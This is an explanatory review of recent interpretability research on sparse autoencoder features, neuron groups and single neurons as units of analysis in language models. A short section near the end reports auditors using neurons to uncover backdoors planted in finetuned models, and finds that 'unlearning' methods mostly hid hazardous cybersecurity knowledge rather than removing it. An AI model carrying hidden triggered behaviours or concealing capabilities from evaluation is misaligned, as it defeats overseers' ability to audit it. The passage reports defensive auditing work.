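None of the SAE designs captured the shapes compactly. For each concept, the researchers added the most useful features one at a time and measured how much of the shape they could rebuild. The reconstruction kept improving well past the number of features needed for compact capture. Each feature typically covered one region of the shape and overlapped with others, so these SAEs fall into the dilution category. When the concept was years, many SAEs had features whose activity repeated every ten years, marking the final digit, as well as features for the decade.

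Individual features differed a great deal between SAEs, but each SAE's features together assigned very similar positions along a given shape. This may be one reason separate training runs produce different dictionaries, since there are many ways to divide up the same curve.

The researchers compared five ways of measuring how closely features are related, using the three most useful features for each of colours, days and temperature. The Ising couplings separated the three concepts well, while cosine similarity and the correlation of activation strengths did not. But a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, worked about as well as the Ising model. That makes sense if the SAEs are diluted, because neighbouring features then fire together. The Ising model's main advantage, detecting groups that never co-activate, is better supported by theory than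 by this comparison of nine features.

The Ising method found groups for temperature, colours and political bias in a whole dictionary of 32,768 features without using labels. It also found a group the researchers hadn't looked for, which tracks the amount of measurement error in scientific text. The method can therefore find meaningful groups, but these examples don't establish what share of its groups are meaningful. Bhalla and colleagues regard the method as a workaround until researchers can train dictionaries whose basic units are shapes.

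### Seven states or a continuous circle

Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the points between the seven days on the circle also have meaning, which the circular arrangement alone doesn't show. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were small. Explicit clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of about the same size. Almost all (99.8%) of the variation between clock times lay outside the plane of the circle.

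They then tested whether the model uses the small part of the early–late direction that lies inside the plane. In prompts like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", they moved the activation for the day up to halfway towards that of the next or previous day. This changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large change along the part of the early–late direction outside the plane moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

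The gaps don't seem to represent uncertainty between two days. With prompts like "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activation stayed near the direction of one of the two days and moved towards the centre as the odds became more even.

Gupta and colleagues also moved activations around the circle at a constant speed. In layer 2, the model's output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. In layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother. They argue that smooth results from steering in late layers don't prove that the representation is continuous, because few layers remain to sharpen the differences. Bhalla and colleagues steered at layer 19 of the same model, so this argument may also apply to the smooth transition they found from Wednesday to Thursday.

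The gaps also seem to be empty in ordinary text. Gupta and colleagues took nearly 50,000 web excerpts that ended with a day of the week and made seven versions of each, one for every day. The points for each day were widely scattered, mostly because the context of an excerpt shifted all seven of its points together. After the researchers removed this shared shift, the points formed seven distinct clusters.

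Together these results favour seven separate states arranged in a circle. If so, an SAE with one feature per day describes the weekday concept rather well, even though it breaks up the circle. The model may not use the circular arrangement to do its calculations. Gupta and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Feucht and others report that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

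Days of the week are an unusually favourable case for separate states, because people rarely need a word for something between Monday and Tuesday. Temperature and colour do have intermediate values, but Gupta and colleagues left them for future work. Part of the sevenfold pattern came from the model's predictions for the day names themselves, although a weaker pattern remained when the researchers excluded those words.

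### The yellow shovel test

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) tested the idea that active features form a list of properties, which it calls the union-of-properties hypothesis. If this is right, adding "yellow" to "shovel" should leave the shovel features on and add features for yellow, because a yellow shovel is still a shovel.

The hypothesis does hold in simple artificial data. The researchers built activations by adding nearly perpendicular directions, each representing an independent concept, and trained SAEs on them. They compared the features active for a pair of concepts with those active for either concept alone. In small experiments, with up to 100 concepts in 50 dimensions, the two sets matched closely, with scores mostly between 0.8 and 1. In larger experiments, the match was poor when the SAE had far too few features but improved sharply as features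 were added.

For language models, they wrote 200 sequences that start with a noun and add up to five adjectives describing colour, size, condition and similar properties. Each phrase went into the sentence "This is a …". They recorded the features active on the noun and counted how many of those present without any adjective disappeared when adjectives were added:

share lost = features active on the bare noun but inactive on the described noun ÷ features active on the bare noun

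If 60 features are active on "shovel" and 36 of them are still active on the same word in "yellow shovel", the share lost is 40%, regardless of how many new features become active.

Adding adjectives to a noun typically removed 20% to 60% of the noun's features. The first adjective removed the most, and each later one usually removed fewer. Deeper layers lost more features, and the loss often levelled off at around 50% after a single adjective. The pattern was broadly similar in eight models, from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 3 27B.

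TopK SAEs can't pass this test, because any newly active feature has to displace an old one. But the Gemma and Mistral SAEs don't fix the number of active features, and they lost features too.

The test counts every feature active on the noun, including some that may have nothing to do with shovels. Adding "yellow" changes the preceding word and moves the noun further into the sentence, so features that track grammar or position could change for that reason alone. Adding a word that doesn't describe the shovel, as in "This is certainly a shovel", would show how much of the loss comes from such changes.

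Many of the missing features had been active in earlier layers. Bolik and colleagues applied each layer's SAE to the layers before it while the model processed the phrase with the adjective. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the missing features had been active in an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. The share was about 40% in Llama-3.1-8B. The model may therefore have already used some of this information and stopped representing it, in which case a single layer gives an incomplete list. Earlier use doesn't explain the missing features that were never active in an earlier layer.

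### Why noun features disappear

Interference from other features is one possible reason a feature fails to fire. Suppose a feature for garden tools has a reading of 0.5 on "shovel" and a threshold of 0.3. If the direction for yellow has an overlap of −0.1 with the garden-tool direction, and yellow is present with strength 3, the reading falls to 0.2. The feature switches off, although the activation still contains just as much of the garden-tool direction.

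Bolik and colleagues found some evidence of this kind of loss. In most models, the missing features' readings on the noun were near zero. Mistral 7B was the clearest exception, with negative readings for almost all of the missing features that had been active earlier.

They then simulated interference by adding random combinations of SAE directions to the activation for a bare noun, with each combination scaled to the activation's length. When every direction had a positive strength, some layers lost about as many features as they had with real adjectives. But in the Gemma models these losses were mainly in early and middle layers, whereas real adjectives caused larger losses in deeper ones. In GPT-2 Small, Llama and Mistral, the random changes caused high losses whether the strengths were positive, negative or mixed. Since real adjectives caused similar losses in all the models, the researchers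 conclude that interference may contribute but can't be the main cause.

However, a random combination of up to 2,000 directions does not represent "yellow" well. A real adjective adds a few particular directions, which may overlap with the noun's features more or less than random ones do. The simulation is therefore stronger evidence against a simple form of interference than against interference between related concepts.

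Feature absorption could also remove noun features, for example if a feature for painted tools fired in place of the general shovel feature. Bolik and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the loss, because Matryoshka SAEs are designed to reduce absorption and showed the same broad pattern as the other SAEs.

But the SAEs in this comparison differ in language model as well as design. The Matryoshka SAEs all came from Gemma 3, and the others came from GPT-2, Llama or Mistral. Comparing two designs on the same model would be more convincing. Researchers could also check whether the directions of newly active features contain those of the missing ones, as absorption would predict.

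The account based on continuous concepts suggests another explanation, which neither group of researchers tested. If several features each cover part of a scale from new to worn, "rusty" could move the model's representation of the shovel along that scale, switching some features off and others on. The model would lose no information, and the old features should switch off because they described a different position. This explanation fits "yellow" less clearly, unless a bare noun already activates features for a typical colour.

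### Agreement with human categories

We might also expect a list of meaningful properties to group words the way people do. Bolik and colleagues took words that psychologists had sorted into categories such as birds. They measured the similarity of every pair both by the cosine similarity of the words' raw activations and by the Jaccard index of their sets of active features.

An algorithm then sorted the words into as many groups as there were human categories. The table shows how closely each model's groups matched the human categories in its best layer, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. For the SAEs, it gives the best score from all the dictionaries tested.

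| Model | Raw activations | Best SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.29 |

SAEs agreed with people slightly better than the raw activations did on the three largest Gemma models, but the comparison there included six dictionaries, which made it more likely that one would score higher by chance. Across all the models, 31 of the 35 dictionaries did worse than the raw activations.

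Neither measure reproduced people's judgements of which members of a category are most typical, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin. The correlations were close to zero for most categories. Feature overlap tracked the similarity of the raw activations much more closely than it tracked human judgement.

Despite these results, the active sets do carry some meaning. When the researchers grouped 30,000 snippets of ordinary text by shared features, many groups had a clear theme, such as political conferences. But counting shared features gives a minor feature as much weight as a central one and ignores how strongly each is active. This could account for some of the disagreement with people even if every feature had a clear meaning.

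### Adding interactions between features

An ordinary SAE adds the same direction for a feature whatever else is active. If "star" and "coffee" together mean the company Starbucks, the sum of the two directions may miss what is specific to the company, so the SAE has a reason to learn a separate Starbucks feature. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, instead let the decoder add something extra for particular combinations:

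x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ + λ₂ Σ fᵢfⱼbᵢⱼ + λ₃ Σ fᵢfⱼfₖgᵢⱼₖ

The first two terms are the ordinary reconstruction. The third adds a direction bᵢⱼ for each pair of features, multiplied by both activations, so the pair contributes nothing unless both are active. The last term does the same for sets of three. Training determines λ₂ and λ₃, and setting both to zero gives an ordinary SAE. The encoder stays the same.

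With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, far too many to give each its own direction. PolySAE instead combines the feature activations into weighted sums, around 64 for GPT-2 Small, and squares each one. Squaring a sum produces the product of each pair of activations in it. For example, (2f₁ + 3f₂)² equals 4f₁² + 12f₁f₂ + 9f₂². The decoder multiplies each square by a learned direction and adds the results, so every pair's contribution is a mixture of the same 64 or so directions. This adds only about 3% to the number of weights in the SAE.

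Koromilas and colleagues tested PolySAE on four language models with three SAE designs. Reconstruction was about as accurate as before. To see whether individual features matched useful concepts, they measured how well a single feature could classify texts by language, topic, sentiment and other labels. Averaged over the three designs, the scores out of 100 were:

| Model | Ordinary SAE | PolySAE | Gain |
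|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66.2 | 77.9 | 11.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 66.8 | 76.3 | 9.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 68.3 | 76.8 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.5 | 67.8 | 3.3 |

The gain shrinks as the models get larger. The models also differ in other ways, and none has more than about 2 billion parameters, so it's unclear whether the gain would disappear in a much larger model.

Koromilas and colleagues argue that the interactions reflect how concepts combine in meaning, beyond how often they occur together. The strength of a learned interaction correlated at only 0.06 with how often the two features were active together. For an ordinary SAE, the covariance between two features' activations correlated at 0.82 with the same count. This is a weak comparison, because the covariance and the count come from the same activations, so a high correlation is expected. The 0.06 correlation shows that interaction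 strength isn't just a measure of frequency, but it doesn't show what the interactions mean.

For more direct evidence, they had GPT-4o mini rate 70,000 strongly interacting pairs on how well each matched a combination of its two features' meanings. About 12% scored above 0.9 out of 1. Ratings for randomly matched pairs would show how many high scores to expect if the model rates leniently.

In a steering test on GPT-2 Small, the researchers added the directions of two features and checked whether a related word became more likely. When they added features for Canada and oil, the model continued the text with "Keystone XL", a pipeline between Canada and the United States. PolySAE did better than an ordinary SAE on 21 of 27 such combinations. The result suggests that training with interactions improves the ordinary directions. It doesn't show what the interaction terms themselves do, because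 the researchers added only the features' own directions, dᵢ and dⱼ, and not the interaction direction bᵢⱼ.

PolySAE could represent yellow shovels without learning a separate feature for the combination. The features for "yellow" and "shovel" could both stay active while the interaction term supplied whatever is particular to the pair. Koromilas and colleagues didn't test whether noun features stay active when adjectives are added. They also used SAE designs that limit the number of active features, including TopK, which can't pass that test.

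The interaction terms can't correct an encoder error. If interference pushes the shovel feature below its threshold, its activation is zero, and so is every product that includes it. PolySAE also can't distinguish a true combination from two concepts that happen to be active on the same token with the same strengths, because the decoder receives identical activations in both cases and adds the same interaction.

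## Groups of neurons, single neurons and the dispute over the right unit

Most of the methods described so far depend on features, which a second network has to learn. Researchers accepted this extra step because single neurons had seemed impossible to interpret. In 2025 and 2026, several teams returned to neurons. One built features directly from groups of neurons, while others argued that most neurons can be interpreted individually.

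### Why researchers moved away from neurons

In Claude 3 Sonnet, 82% of sampled features had no neuron correlated with them above 0.3. Automated explanations also fitted randomly chosen features better than randomly chosen neurons. Both results suggested that features were better units of analysis than neurons.

Neurons in older models had looked even less interpretable. Cammarata recalls that in Anthropic's one-layer model from 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable that year, even by its most generous measure. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early image classifier, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to understand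 than ones based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

The correlation result shows that few features are copies of a neuron, but the neurons could still have clear meanings. Suppose that in a sample of a million tokens, the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active on one token, and a neuron for suspension bridges is active on that token and 19 others. The correlation between their on/off patterns is only 0.22, although the neuron has a clear meaning. The test with written explanations is more direct, but it covered only what activates each unit, not what the unit does to the output.

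### Building features from groups of neurons

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2026), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, kept the idea of a feature as a weighted combination, but built each one from the neurons of a single MLP layer. Their method is semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF). It starts from a table A of activations, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and looks for two smaller tables whose product is close to A:

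A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, with one weight per neuron that can be positive or negative. Each column of Y gives the amount of every feature in one token. These amounts can't be negative, and the "semi" in the name means that only Y has this constraint.

Here is an invented example with three neurons, two features and three tokens. The first table is Z.

| | Monday feature | Tuesday feature |
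|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Neuron 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 4 |

If the first token contains one unit of Monday, the second two units of Tuesday, and the third one unit of each, the product ZY is:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Neuron 2 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 8 | 4 |

Neuron 1 is active for both days, so its activation alone doesn't identify the day. The pattern over all three neurons does.

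Without the constraint on Y, other features could rebuild the same table equally well, such as the sum of the two columns of Z (4, 2, 4) and their difference (0, 4, −4). Token 2 (Tuesday) would then be the sum minus the difference, which is an unnatural description. The constraint rules out this pair because it only allows features to be added, but it doesn't always leave a single solution.

*Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2025), the preprint of the same study, gives the procedure. The algorithm starts from random tables, then alternates between finding the best Z for the current Y and adjusting Y while keeping it nonnegative. Both steps reduce the total squared error. The algorithm also keeps only the largest few per cent of the weights in each column of Z and sets the rest to zero, so that each feature is a small group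 of neurons. Since each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, a feature's effect on the stream is the sum of these vectors, each multiplied by the neuron's weight in the feature.

Shafran and colleagues tested whether their SNMF features detect concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. GPT-4o mini described what each feature responds to, and they generated five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. They divided the feature's average similarity to the first set by its average similarity to the second, and took the logarithm as the score. More than 75% of features scored above zero, which is a low bar because it only means that a feature matched its own sentences better than the neutral ones. SNMF did about as well as public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and better than SAEs of the same size trained on the same data.

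The steering results were more favourable to SNMF. The researchers amplified a feature while the model continued the words "I think that", and GPT-4o mini rated the results for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept. The researchers tried seven strengths in both directions and kept each feature's best result. SNMF features beat SAE features in every layer tested. SNMF features also often matched or beat a supervised method that subtracts average activations on 72 neutral sentences from those on 72 sentences about the concept.

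The comparison with public SAEs is somewhat uneven because it used 100 SNMF features and 100 random features from far larger SAE dictionaries. The SAE features probably cover narrower concepts, which are harder to work into an arbitrary sentence. SAEs of equal size avoid this problem, but Shafran and colleagues had trouble training them and think more tuning would help. They also tested fewer than 500 SNMF features at a time, so nobody yet knows whether the method works at the scale of the large dictionaries.

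Their most interesting result for this dispute concerns the features for the seven days of the week, which shared a core of neurons. Each day also had neurons of its own. The researchers amplified the shared and day-specific neurons separately in GPT-2 Large and measured the change in the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds by about 2.7 if the other logits stay the same.

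| Neurons amplified | Change for the matching day | Change for the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Shared core | +4.7 to +6.0 for every day | |

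The core neurons promote all the days of the week, and the other neurons select one of them. The neurons for Tuesday do this mostly by suppressing the other days. Shafran and colleagues suggest that when a large SAE splits a general feature into specific ones, the split may reflect this arrangement in the model and not just a quirk of SAE training.

### A fairer baseline for neurons

Earlier comparisons may have made neurons look worse than they are. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier work compared SAE features with the MLP's output. In Llama-3.1-8B, that output has 4,096 numbers per token, and each combines contributions from all 14,336 neurons in the layer. The researchers instead compared features with the neurons' own activations.

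They used sentence beginnings such as "The parents", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". A circuit is a small set of units that accounts for such a preference. To find one, the researchers estimated each unit's effect on the answer and kept the units with the largest effects. They replaced the activations of all other units with averages and calculated:

faithfulness = (preference with the circuit − preference with no units) ÷ (preference in the full model − preference with no units)

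If the logit difference in favor of "are" is 5 in the full model, 4.6 in the circuit alone, and 1 in a model with every unit set to its average activation, faithfulness is (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.9. The researchers also ran the reverse test, setting the circuit's units to their average activations and keeping everything else, which should eliminate the preference for "are" if the circuit is complete.

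Circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. SAE features still had a slight advantage over neurons, but it disappeared with a better method of estimating each unit's effect. With that method, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. This total counts a neuron once for each token on which the circuit uses it.

This removes one argument for SAEs, that they are needed to get small circuits. Arora and colleagues add that using neurons leaves no reconstruction error and needs no extra training. But the main tests cover four simple kinds of sentence, with 40 held-out examples of each, and a small circuit can still consist of units that nobody can label. Their replication of an earlier case study gives better evidence on labelling. In that study, a model names a state's capital after reading the name of another city in the state. The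 replication found that small sets of neurons represented intermediate steps, such as getting from the city to the state, and that steering them changed the answer.

### The argument that most neurons have one job

In October 2026, Cammarata made a much broader claim about labelling. In most recent language models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one of which, the gate, has passed through a nonlinearity. If the gate is 3 and the other number is −2, the activation is −6, and the neuron subtracts its output vector instead of adding it. A neuron can do different things when its activation is positive and when it is negative, so Cammarata counts each sign separately and calls it a pole.

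In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron with one use acquires a related one during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then also to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which lacks the original letters. Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its uses were unrelated. Under superposition, the combination of uses would be largely arbitrary.

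The essay also revisits the image classifier Inception v1, which has a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks this neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had been easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general instead of several for particular kinds, but these neurons didn't seem to combine unrelated things.

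That experiment is good evidence that architecture caused much of the confusion in Inception v1. It is weaker evidence about language models, where researchers improved their tools at the same time as the models changed. In one case Cammarata describes, a neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool analyzed only earlier text. The neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next.

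The 90% figure depends on several choices, including whether to count weaker activations and whether to treat similar idioms in two languages as one job or two. For the Titanic neuron, counting weaker activations brings in more related uses, such as other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and the figure as a rough guide.

It's also easy to find a connection between two things after seeing them together. In a blind test, researchers could show judges pairs of uses, some from the same neuron and some from different neurons, and ask which pairs are related. If branching explains most mixtures, the judges should do much better than chance. Researchers could then check copies of the model saved during training to see whether the second use grew out of the first.

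### Strong and weak activations

Tigges and colleagues followed the essay with measurements on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. They kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

They then traced which other neurons drive each neuron and which use its output, and grouped its activations into "modes" by these connections. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. Some had more, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode.

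AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote a description of each. A model given only the description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In another test, the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that replacing those activations could repair. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than any text in a 10-billion-token collection.

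The 95% figure has the same weakness as detection scores for features, since even the label "American states" would score well for the Colorado neuron. The replacement test is harder to pass with a vague label because it requires the right activation on each token. However, it covers only strong activations, where Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect and descriptions work best.

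In a reply, inneratom-ai noted that the ablation had left untouched one shared expert, which processes every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When all neurons were ranked together instead of layer by layer, the model needed 12% to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

The reply also tested whether the result holds for other models, 23 in all. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of ordinary, non-expert models, by 1.4 to 6.1 times. Larger models are sparser in the share of neurons they need, but anyone tracing everything that affects a prediction has more neurons to examine.

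For the largest Gemma 3 model, that comes to roughly 5,000 neurons per layer, while an SAE usually has at most a few hundred active features. SAE reconstructions may well increase the loss by more than 2.9%, so the two counts aren't directly comparable. These counts also don't contradict the circuits of 200 neurons, which only had to preserve a choice between two verbs. A model predicting ordinary text also has to get spelling, names, facts and much else right.

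Part of the apparent selectivity of neurons in experts may come from the router. If an expert receives only computer code, its neurons can't respond to poetry, whatever their weights. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The reply didn't include this check for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, whose router depends much less on which token it is sorting.

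### Reading a neuron by what it adds

The early evidence against using neurons as the unit of analysis came mostly from the text that activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examines what each neuron contributes to the output. Because a neuron's output vector is fixed, researchers can examine which words it makes more likely.

Later layers process the vector before it reaches the output, which makes the question hard to answer from the vector alone. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, takes this processing into account. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, as a way to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, describes the measurement: nudge the residual stream at one layer and record how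 the final layer moves. Averaging these responses over many tokens and prompts gives a table of numbers J for that layer. For a neuron with output vector v, the effect on each possible next token is roughly

scores = U J v

where U is the table that the model itself uses to turn its final vector into a score for every token.

Because J is an average, it describes a neuron's typical effect. If adding v raises the score for "John" by 2 in half of all contexts and does nothing in the rest, the J-lens gives 1. Some contexts produce very noisy measurements. Anthropic's October 2026 update describes a refined version, the J++ lens, that sorts activations into clusters, measures each one separately and mostly discards clusters that give poor readings.

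A neuron's effect on the output can explain activations that seem unrelated. Neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention "John", but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to output "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

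This result doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning in every sense. Someone who sees the John neuron fire can predict its effect, but still can't tell whether the text is about passwords or the Bible. The J-lens also expresses everything in terms of words, but a neuron that marks the inside of a quotation might mainly affect later layers and have no obvious list of words.

Two other findings from the same study address older objections to using neurons as the unit of analysis. When the researchers moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so someone studying neurons may avoid some of the matching between layers that separate SAEs require. The researchers usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

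The finding about facts supports both sides of the dispute. Each neuron can be interpreted on its own, as Cammarata argues, but the fact is represented by a group of neurons. Similarly, removing any one of the six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an" had almost no effect.

### What counts as one meaning

Some of the disagreement comes from using the same word for different properties. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria that researchers use to decide whether a unit has a single meaning, and notes that a unit can pass one and fail another. The evidence on neurons looks quite different from one criterion to the next:

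| Criterion | Evidence on neurons |
|---|---|
| Activates on a coherent set of inputs | Median score of 0 out of 14 in a one-layer model from 2023; about 90% of poles have one main job in Qwen3-32B, by Cammarata's estimate |
| Has an accurate short description | Worse than features in Claude 3 Sonnet; 95% accuracy against random text in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
| Plays one causal role | One mode, or one dominant mode, for most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
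| Reliably detects a concept | Better than keyword search for harmful text, usually worse than trained classifiers |

The John neuron meets the criterion of having a causal role but arguably not that of having coherent inputs. One could also argue that its inputs are coherent, since both are contexts where "John" comes next. Cammarata makes this kind of argument about the Titanic neuron.

The criterion should depend on the purpose. A researcher who wants to detect conversations about malware needs a unit that activates reliably on malware and rarely on anything else. The unit's effect on the model's output matters more when the goal is to explain why the model wrote a particular word.

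Both camps also get their best results from strong activations. The weak activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature often had little to do with the bridge, and this problem is worse for neurons. An SAE feature is exactly zero on most tokens, while a neuron in a recent model almost never is, so researchers have many more weak neuron activations to explain or ignore.

### Replies from the feature side

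The strongest reason to keep features is that a model has more concepts than neurons. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons, or 918,000 poles. If a language model can detect millions of concepts, as Google DeepMind has suggested, most of them can't have their own pole, even if every pole clearly represents one concept. The model would have to represent a rarely mentioned London borough with a combination of neurons, and researchers would still need a way to find it. In the MIT Technology Review summary, Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

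Disproving superposition would also not show that neurons are good units. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other ways for a neuron to respond to several things. A layer with two neurons might represent one concept by activating both neurons positively and another by activating the first positively and the second negatively. The first neuron then responds to both concepts, although there are no more concepts than neurons. Here the right units would be the two combinations.

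*I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) offers a way to reconcile much of the evidence. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not among the MLP neurons. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. Llama-3.1-8B has about 112 neurons for every dimension of its residual stream, so their output vectors have to overlap. On this view, SAEs could be useful for separating features in the stream even if each neuron that writes to it is interpretable. Linsefors argues partly from toy models, so this is still a prediction about real ones.

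Several well-known researchers doubt that the return to neurons changes much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. All three reacted before Tigges and colleagues published their measurements. But Hilton's objection would hold even if every neuron had a good label, because a list of what hundreds of thousands of neurons do would not explain how they work together.

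### Using neurons in safety work

Neurons may be useful even before the dispute over the right unit is settled. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons without labelled examples, using the passages that activate each neuron, automated descriptions and J-lens readings. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less accurately than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

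Neurons have an advantage when researchers compare a model before and after finetuning (further training for a specific purpose). Both versions have the same neurons, so an auditor can compare them one by one, whereas a dictionary trained on the first version may not fit the second. Shone and Dunlap tried this on models trained to have hidden problems, including backdoors (behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger). Neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and the finetuned models seemed to reuse functions that the neurons already had.

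They also examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and studying the neurons helped them see how. Low accuracy on a test of such knowledge is therefore weak evidence that the model no longer has it.

### Comparisons still to be made

No published study seems to have run the same full set of tests on neurons and features in one modern language model. The 95% accuracy for neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is higher than many detection scores for features, but the tests used different models, labelling systems and passages. A fair comparison would have the same agents describe both kinds of unit and then test the descriptions on near misses, such as passages about Utah for a Colorado neuron. It should also include neuron groups, which Shafran and colleagues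 compared mainly with SAEs and the supervised method, not with single neurons.

Researchers also need to separate the effect of better tools from the effect of newer models. They could do this by running today's agents on the one-layer model from 2023. If its neurons are readable, the old tools were inadequate. If not, something about larger or newer models makes neurons easier to read.

Another useful test would count how many neurons, neuron groups or SAE features a model needs to process ordinary text with a fixed rise in loss of, say, 2.9%. Arora and colleagues made this kind of comparison only for particular tasks. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the claim that 90% of poles have one main job.

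## What features and groups have shown about model behaviour

To explain why a model gave a particular answer, researchers have to work back from the answer to the units that produced it, because a clear label for a neuron or feature isn't enough. They began with answers about simple facts, such as the capital of a state, and have since tried to find out why models misbehave. Features have helped in some of these investigations, but simpler methods have often worked as well or better.

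### Estimating a feature's effect on an answer

Ablation tests a feature's effect directly, but every feature needs its own run. With 300 active features per token, a 20-token prompt would take 6,000 runs. Templeton and colleagues also used attribution, a quicker method that estimates all the effects together. They chose the model's answer and an alternative, and subtracted the alternative's logit from the answer's to get a difference L. The attribution of feature i on a token is then

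attribution = fᵢ × (dᵢ · ∇L)

where fᵢ is the feature's activation and dᵢ is its direction. The gradient ∇L lists how fast L changes with each entry of the activation vector, so its dot product with the direction is the change in L per unit of the feature. If L rises by 0.5 per unit and the feature is active at 4, its attribution is 2. Removing the feature should then lower L by about 2, which divides the odds of the answer over the alternative by about 7.4.

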